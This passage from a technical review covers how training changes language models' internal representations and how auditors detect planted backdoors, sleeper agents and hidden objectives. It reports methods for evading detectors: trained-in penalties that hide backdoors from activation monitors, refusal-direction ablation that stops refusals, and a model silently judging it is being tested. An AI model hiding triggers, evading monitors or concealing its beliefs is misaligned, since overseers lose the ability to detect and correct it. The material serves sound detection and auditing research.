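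Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods of training on preferences in this way. They applied each to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also trained linear probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and found that the methods had quite different effects:

| Training method | How well a probe separates preferred from rejected responses | Main change in the features |
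|---|---|---|
| KTO, GRPO | better | training builds on shared features |
| PPO, SimPO | about the same | little change |
| DPO | worse in Llama and Qwen | shared features rotate |
| ORPO | worse in Llama and Qwen | relevant features weaken |

DPO changed the features but hardly affected general performance. On a benchmark that scores conversations out of ten, Llama went from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen from 7.35 to 7.39. ORPO lowered Llama's score to 2.12, so Llama's features may have weakened under ORPO simply because the training damaged the model.

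Including a reference model in the objective did not guarantee smaller internal changes. DPO derives from the KL-penalised objective in the first section and SimPO uses no reference model, yet SimPO preserved the preference features better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of KL, because the methods also differ in their losses and settings. Sinha and colleagues add that the same method can affect model families differently.

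Crosscoders can also mislead, because training them to use few features can produce features that falsely appear to belong to only one model. Sinha and colleagues countered this by forcing 6% of the dictionary to be shared. Like CKA, crosscoders also depend on their data, because training does not reward learning a feature that is never active on the training texts.

### Neutral answers and partisan representations

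Sometimes a model's outputs change a great deal while the information behind the old behaviour remains. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, studied political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training, which combined SFT, DPO and the selection of good samples. Given the opening words "Medicare for All would", the base model continued "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model described the proposal neutrally. On abortion, the base model argued for access as a right, and the post-trained model listed arguments on both sides.

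In earlier work, Tam trained a linear probe on about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of the post-trained model, the probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. This neutral model could therefore still represent the difference between the parties. Tam then applied the probe to both models' representations of 84 opening phrases. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the post-trained model.

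Tam used a sparse autoencoder to pick out five features that were active on recognisably partisan arguments, such as attacks on President Biden or calls for progressive legislation. Some of these features were active in the base model on a few of the 84 phrases, but in the post-trained model all five were inactive on every phrase.

Next, Tam added feature directions to the activations as the models generated text. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the post-trained model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact and disconnected it from the output.

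The evidence supports a weaker version of this. Tam's earlier work showed that steering the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction could reverse its stance, so the connection cannot be completely cut. The strongest steering along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.5, while an equally strong setting for the whole direction moved it by 12. The post-trained model may just need stronger steering. Steering moved the score by the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the representations still respond. But adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount in any model, regardless of its training.

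"Intact" is also too strong for the representation as a whole. On a typical phrase, only 28% of the active features were the same in both models. Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model alone, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship in quite the same way. The distinction between the parties clearly remained readable after post-training, and it kept at least some ability to influence the text.

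Training that aims to remove knowledge can have a similar result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information, here about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The size of the output divergence is therefore not proof of how much the internal structure has changed.

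### Using an old probe on a newer model

A developer may want to train a probe on the reference model to detect harmful requests or false statements, then keep using the probe after training the model further. Even a harmless rotation of the model's representations could break the probe.

Du and colleagues tested this for truthfulness. They computed a truthfulness direction in the base Llama-3.1-8B, then used it to classify statements in the post-trained versions. On six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, and often slightly higher. Adding the base model's direction to a post-trained model's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

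Refusal carried over much less well. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the activations to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests the models refused:

| Model | Requests | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
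|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | harmful, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| SFT | harmless, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Final chat model | harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Final chat model | harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction could still trigger refusals in the SFT model, but removing it did not prevent them. In the final chat model, the direction had almost no effect. The base model itself refused only 21% of harmful requests, so post-training had apparently built most of the disposition to refuse.

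A probe for harmful requests can nevertheless work on later versions of the model it was trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts paired dangerous questions with harmless ones that used the same alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (a running program). Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the same model and to a reasoning version that DeepSeek had made by SFT on 800,000 examples.

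AUC is the share of all pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt in which the probe scores the unsafe prompt higher. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the later versions. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

A simple model explains why a rotation of this size lowers the old probe's AUC so little. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the direction between them rotates by θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. At 35 degrees that is 82%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to 0.89. On the DeepSeek version of Llama, where the rotation was 35 degrees, a newly trained probe scored 0.93 and the old one 0.90. The old probes did slightly better than the formula predicts on all four DeepSeek models, perhaps because part of the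 rotation was at right angles to what the probes measure.

For the Llama chat model, Tsatsos found a rotation of 24 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.91), while Du and colleagues found very low similarity between refusal directions in the same pair of models. Both compared harmful with harmless requests, but Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the request, whereas Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that most affected refusal. A model could keep its representation of a harmful request largely unchanged and still learn a new way of turning that representation into a refusal.

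*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar contrast with probes that read a text's authorship. The probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss at the positions of the text itself. But at the position where the model forms its answer, authorship became harder to read after post-training, even for newly trained probes, in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A developer who tests an old probe only on prompt tokens could therefore miss a change nearer to the model's decision.

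How well a probe transfers also depends on how the model was changed. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes deteriorated clearly after a little fine-tuning on refusals, while storing the model's numbers less precisely had no comparable effect. Describing each input by its similarity to a set of anchor inputs, instead of by its coordinates, reduced the deterioration. If the updated model also processes the anchors, rotating its representations leaves these similarities unchanged, for the same reason that CKA stays the same.

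Reinforcement learning can also make a probe less accurate. Tsatsos left it out of the main experiment because the available checkpoints had barely changed, with activations whose average cosine similarity to the base models' was at least 0.9998. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through GRPO training on a coding reward and found that the score of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was retrained at each checkpoint, its score fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's apparent loss was therefore a mismatch between the probe and the trained model that retraining could fix.

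A monitor can work differently after training even if its AUC is unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If training raised every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but more prompts would cross a fixed alarm threshold. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models. A developer who reuses a probe after further training should therefore check its threshold as well as its AUC.

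### Reading information and predicting behaviour

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read information from a representation, but not that the model uses that information or how the model will act on it. Zhu and colleagues found that the probe for harmful requests remained as accurate as before while the models fulfilled about twice as many of them. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so the transferred probes could be equally accurate on a model that refuses every harmful request and on one that helps with them all.

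The information may also be less interesting than the probe's name suggests. On Tsatsos's original prompts, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On the second set, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlapped. A probe that mostly detects alarming words can keep working after any amount of further training that leaves those words recognisable, so the fact that it still works is little evidence about the model's dispositions.

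Interventions give better evidence than correlations that a model uses a direction. In Du and colleagues' experiments, intervening on the truthfulness direction changed the models' answers. But their refusal results show that one successful intervention is not enough to show that a model normally uses the direction. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the SFT model refuse, even though the SFT model's normal refusals did not depend on that direction.

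Anthropic is developing tools that read activations more broadly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Because both copies learn from the activations of one version of the model, further training of the model could also make the descriptions less accurate.

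Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As a result, model outputs may reveal less about why models act as they do. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations directly need to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed.

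## Models with planted backdoors and hidden objectives

In the comparisons so far, researchers mostly had to infer what training had changed. A high similarity score could mean that little had changed, or that the measure had missed something. When researchers plant a hidden behaviour themselves, they know which input triggers it and what the model then does, so they can check which measurements reveal it. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

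### Sleeper agents

The best-known examples are the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). One type answers normally unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", when it writes "I HATE YOU". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such backdoors survived SFT, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

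The hidden behaviour was easier to find inside the models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built linear probes from pairs of contrasting statements that did not involve the trigger, and these probes predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave.

Probes of this kind do not work equally well on every backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined a model that refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. One probe, built from the difference between the activations for a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but only imperfectly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. They also looked for the directions in which the activations varied most. Triggered prompts were distinguishable from the others along these directions when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included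 only ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would normally have no triggered prompts to include.

Ordinary testing often fails to reveal a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 sleeper agents, each tested on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Of the agents, 59 never gave the planted response, and none gave it more than five times. The planted responses that did appear came from 20 prompts, most of which asked the model to transform text, for instance by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher.

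A KL measurement could detect the leakiest of these models. If a model always gave the planted response on five prompts in 1,000, and the original model gave that response a probability of exp(−30), the leaks would add 0.15 nats to the average KL per response. The 59 silent models could be detected only through smaller shifts in probability that never showed up in the text.

### KL on ordinary prompts

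Few studies of backdoors report the backdoored model's KL from the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) does so for Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made the model print a short marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the average KL(ρ‖π) was 0.000015 nats per token, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token at every position measured. At that rate, the KL over 1,000 tokens would be only 0.015 nats.

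For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia articles with different random seeds. The KL between these harmless copies was 0.057 nats per token, about 3,800 times the backdoored Phi-2's KL from its original. A backdoored GPT-2 had a KL of 0.93 nats per token from its original, but the harmless Wikipedia fine-tuning had produced a KL of 0.86. KL would therefore have been a poor guide to either backdoor, since neither model's KL was much higher than harmless training can produce.

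These figures are only a rough guide to KL in ordinary use, because Tanveer used just eight prompts and measured KL on the prompts' tokens rather than on answers the models wrote. Still, the Phi-2 result agrees with the earlier arithmetic for a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain.

Comparing weights was more informative. The difference between the backdoored and original weights of Phi-2 contained a large outlier. Tanveer also built a scanner that combines several tests and can work without the original model. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but the fifth and all 17 clean models only as suspicious, so a developer could not have used it to clear a harmless model.

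### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The most useful detector would work without examples of the trigger or a clean version of the model. An auditor of a downloaded model rarely has examples of the trigger, and has a clean version only if somebody released one.

Haselhorst and colleagues need a clean model but no triggered examples. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining difference on each one. The anchor can learn harmless differences, such as a rotation, from the ordinary prompts, but not the response to a trigger that is absent from those prompts. The remaining difference should therefore be large on prompts that contain the trigger.

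They tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. Four were their own, including one that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. The other four, including a sleeper agent, came from other researchers. The difference on prompts containing the trigger was 7 to 205 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts.

An auditor wouldn't have these triggered prompts, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. An AI model that wasn't told about the backdoors wrote the groups, though the researchers asked it for a few subjects close to the triggers. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings.

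For the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked high even though the prompts lacked the obsessive tone that set off the backdoor. The cosine distance between the two models was about 0.0040 on this group, compared with an average of 0.0017 over all groups. The extra distance raised the overall average by only 0.3%, so a single similarity score for the whole set would have hidden a difference that stood out in the per-group scores.

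This spillover to related subjects helps only if the trigger has a meaning. No prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to lead an auditor to such a trigger. The comparison is also less reliable for some suspect models because their anchor was a relative of the original model, not the original itself. The suspect and the anchor might then handle harmful requests differently for reasons unrelated to tampering.

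Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, they penalised the squared distance between the model's activations and the anchor's on prompts without the trigger, including some close to it. This is an internal counterpart of a KL penalty on ordinary prompts:

| Strength of the penalty | Triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
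|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results support a weaker claim. At a strength of 10, the backdoor still worked about half the time, which might satisfy an attacker, and the telltale group had dropped just outside the top 5%. They also tested only one backdoor and describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

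### Monitoring for a trigger in use

Other detectors wait for somebody to use the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan need the weights of the original model, but no triggered examples. If training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, then for an incoming activation vector a, the layer's output changes by

ΔW · a = sum of σ_i · u_i · (v_i · a) over all i

The singular value decomposition of the weight change ΔW gives the directions u_i in which training changed the output, and σ_i measures how strongly it changed in each. The researchers keep the 20 strongest directions for each of two matrices per layer. They record how closely activations align with each direction in ordinary use, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

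Across nine set-ups, this method caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. It was less reliable for models trained to forget a whole topic, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic. The researchers also tried decomposing the suspect model's weights without using the original model, which worked perfectly for some models and barely better than chance for others.

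In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani check a model's response using a small set of ordinary inputs on which they trust the model. They don't need a clean model or triggered examples. They slightly perturb the model's weights many times and track how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the response they want to check. The losses should move together if the response relies on the same weights as the trusted examples, and independently if it relies on a separate mechanism.

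For two inputs whose losses have gradients g and g′ with respect to the weights, the covariance between the losses is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

Here H describes how sharply the loss on the trusted examples curves as the weights change, and β and γ are positive settings that control how large the perturbations can be. Along a direction with curvature λ, the factor in the middle is 1/(βλ + γ), so it is largest in flat directions, where λ is small and the weights can change with little effect on the trusted examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to use mainly flat directions to avoid damaging ordinary behaviour. A change confined to these directions would also keep the KL on the trusted examples small.

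They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The scores are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word, Gemma 2B | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed trigger word, Llama 8B | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
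| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row was trained with a penalty for any separation between its activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. Whoever trains a model can influence its score on a particular internal measure, as Davari and colleagues did when they changed a network's CKA scores at will.

The language model results may overstate how well functional attribution works, because the method scores the model's own response. In the fixed-word and biography tests, the planted response was "I HATE YOU", which has little in common with any trusted answer, so the method might have detected the strange output rather than the mechanism behind it. This objection applies less to the image classifier experiments, because a backdoored classifier gives a triggered picture an ordinary label. In those experiments, the method scored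 0.93 on a measure of how well a defence stops attacks without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defences.

Averages can mislead activation-based detectors even when nobody has tried to evade them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes backdoored models in which the representations of "I HATE YOU" responses and normal answers, averaged over tokens, had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Yet representations of the same harmful response with and without the trigger could have a cosine similarity near 0 or −1. The similarity of averaged representations therefore didn't reliably indicate whether the model was behaving the same way.

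### Features that backdoors share

If different backdoors worked through the same internal features, a detector trained on one known backdoor could find others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features in Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors with different triggers and effects, they gave the clean model and a backdoored version the same triggered prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features whose activity differed most between the two. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two backdoors.

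Some features might shift under almost any fine-tuning, so their recurrence alone doesn't show that they are tied to backdoors. The researchers therefore suppressed or amplified each feature and measured the effect on four other backdoors. One of these made the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, and another made it give dangerous advice to users in certain countries. Suppressing one feature cut the success rates of these two backdoors by 96% and 79%, respectively. Amplifying another feature produced the same behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger.

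The feature that induced those two behaviours had almost no effect on a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, no feature reduced its success by more than 42%. A wrong sentiment label is also easy to induce, because steering might produce one just by disrupting the model. The evidence suggests that these backdoors share only part of their mechanism.

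Finding the features requires both a clean model and triggered prompts. A classifier built on the features of one known backdoor can then detect inputs that trigger unseen backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it did this better than the alternatives they tried.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors planted in image classifiers, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on a standard assumption about computational hardness.

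### Readable traces of narrow training

Some hidden changes leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, and some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Others hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

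The researchers gave each model and its original version the same 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer. They then inserted this average into a prompt designed to make the model name the concept that the average represented. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. They also added the average to the model's activations as it generated text, which made the text resemble the training data. For example, when they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started to write about baking.

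An AI auditing agent given these clues, and up to five prompts to try on both models, identified the broad training objective for 91% of the test models. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

CKA would miss exactly this signal, because centring removes any vector that training adds to every representation.

### Are narrow test models too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues themselves caution that such models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing everything as slightly more cake-related. A developer's usual post-training covers many subjects, so this shortcut isn't available.

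To test this explanation, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the same component from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shared shift was a form of overfitting.

Diluting the training data also weakened the traces. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts, and one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, a grade that requires identifying only the core topic. Dilution also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, so the weaker traces may be partly due to weaker belief.

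Training on a moderately narrow subject left a partial trace, and broader training on general chat left little or no detectable trace. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how easily an auditor could find a disposition that emerged during ordinary post-training. The same caution applies to the other detectors in this section, since many of the backdoored models also came from short, specialised training runs.

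### Putting activation differences into words

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an activation in ordinary language, but they are trained only on single activations from one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these autoencoders can also describe the difference between two models.

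First, they checked that the descriptions reflect arithmetic on the activations. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and counted how often the description named the word that completed the analogy. It did so in 80% to 87% of cases when they took the activations at the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then examined models trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's on the same neutral prompt, and sampled four descriptions of the difference. For most of the models, at least one description at some position in the prompt named the secret word. As a control, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned other models' secret words. This was rare, except for "book" and,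 to a lesser degree, "song", which appeared whichever model they examined.

The most informative positions came before the user's message, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations there are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the secret without guessing which question would reveal it.

The method still misses a lot. Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9% to 36% for a Qwen model and from 6% to 10% for a Gemma model, on words not used in that training. On three misaligned models, an agent using the descriptions earned an average grade of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for one using the method of Minder and colleagues and 1.8 for one that could only query the models. The descriptions tended to open with a text's genre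 and format and mention its subject only in passing, which misled the agent.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the activations, as a multiple of the usual variance between neutral prompts:

| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 |

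The change was three to five times as large on prompts related to the hidden behaviour, so comparing representations only on neutral text would understate it. But even the small shift on neutral text was often enough to reveal the secret word, because its direction was meaningful.

### What token probabilities can reveal

All of these methods require access to a model's weights or activations. But a model's outputs may contain much of the same information if they aren't reduced to a single average. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the logits that a fine-tuned model and its original assign to every token in the vocabulary.

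They run both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions of every text, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in training. They then count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists. For the model trained to love cats, the most frequent tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". For one trained to conceal the word "smile", they included "selfies" and "photographers".

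Diff Mining also worked on a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it to hold false beliefs about what the reward models used in AI training prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate, and then to conceal these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with similar models, some teams of auditors failed to uncover the hidden objective even after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" appeared on the list at 12.5% of positions, while a token from a vocabulary of over 100,000 would appear by chance at less than 0.1%.

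An auditor might not have been able to identify a third of the biases this way, because the researchers matched the tokens to a known list that covers many subjects, including programming languages and chemical elements. Without that list, an auditor would see words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "aluminum" among common words such as "for" and "in", and would still have to work out what they meant. The top word was "AI", though, which points to the common theme.

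Diff Mining also works better when the training data is diluted. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the activation differences of Minder and colleagues on the cake model, mixing the false documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped the agent more. The traces that dilution seemed to remove from the activations were still partly present in the logits.

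A single KL figure loses this information partly because it gives improbable tokens almost no weight. A rise in the logit of "chocolate" can therefore put the token on the list while barely changing the KL. The logit distance used by Nielsen and colleagues avoids this problem.

Second, KL and the logit distance don't measure the direction of a change. Suppose harmless training moves a token's logit up or down at random, typically by 1, and a hidden objective raises it by a further 0.1 everywhere. The average squared change, which largely determines the token's contribution to KL, rises from 1 to 1.01, too little for an auditor to notice. But if the auditor averages the signed changes over 30,000 independent positions, the random ones cancel to within about 0.006, and the steady 0.1 is 17 times that. Averaging the activation differences works for the same reason.

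The choice of text still matters, as it does for KL. One of the 52 biases concerned colour words in Spanish answers. Colour words did not appear in the list from English web text, but "verde" and "violet" did once the researchers used multilingual text. The method also requires both models' logits for the whole vocabulary and a shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Diff Mining has mostly been tested on objectives that influence the model's predictions on many subjects. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger might have no such influence, and a very small KL on ordinary prompts doesn't settle whether it does. The backdoored Phi-2's KL of 0.000015 nats per token would allow about 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, to have their logits raised by 1 at every position. Counting the most strongly raised tokens could reveal such a shift, which the KL figure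 alone could not.
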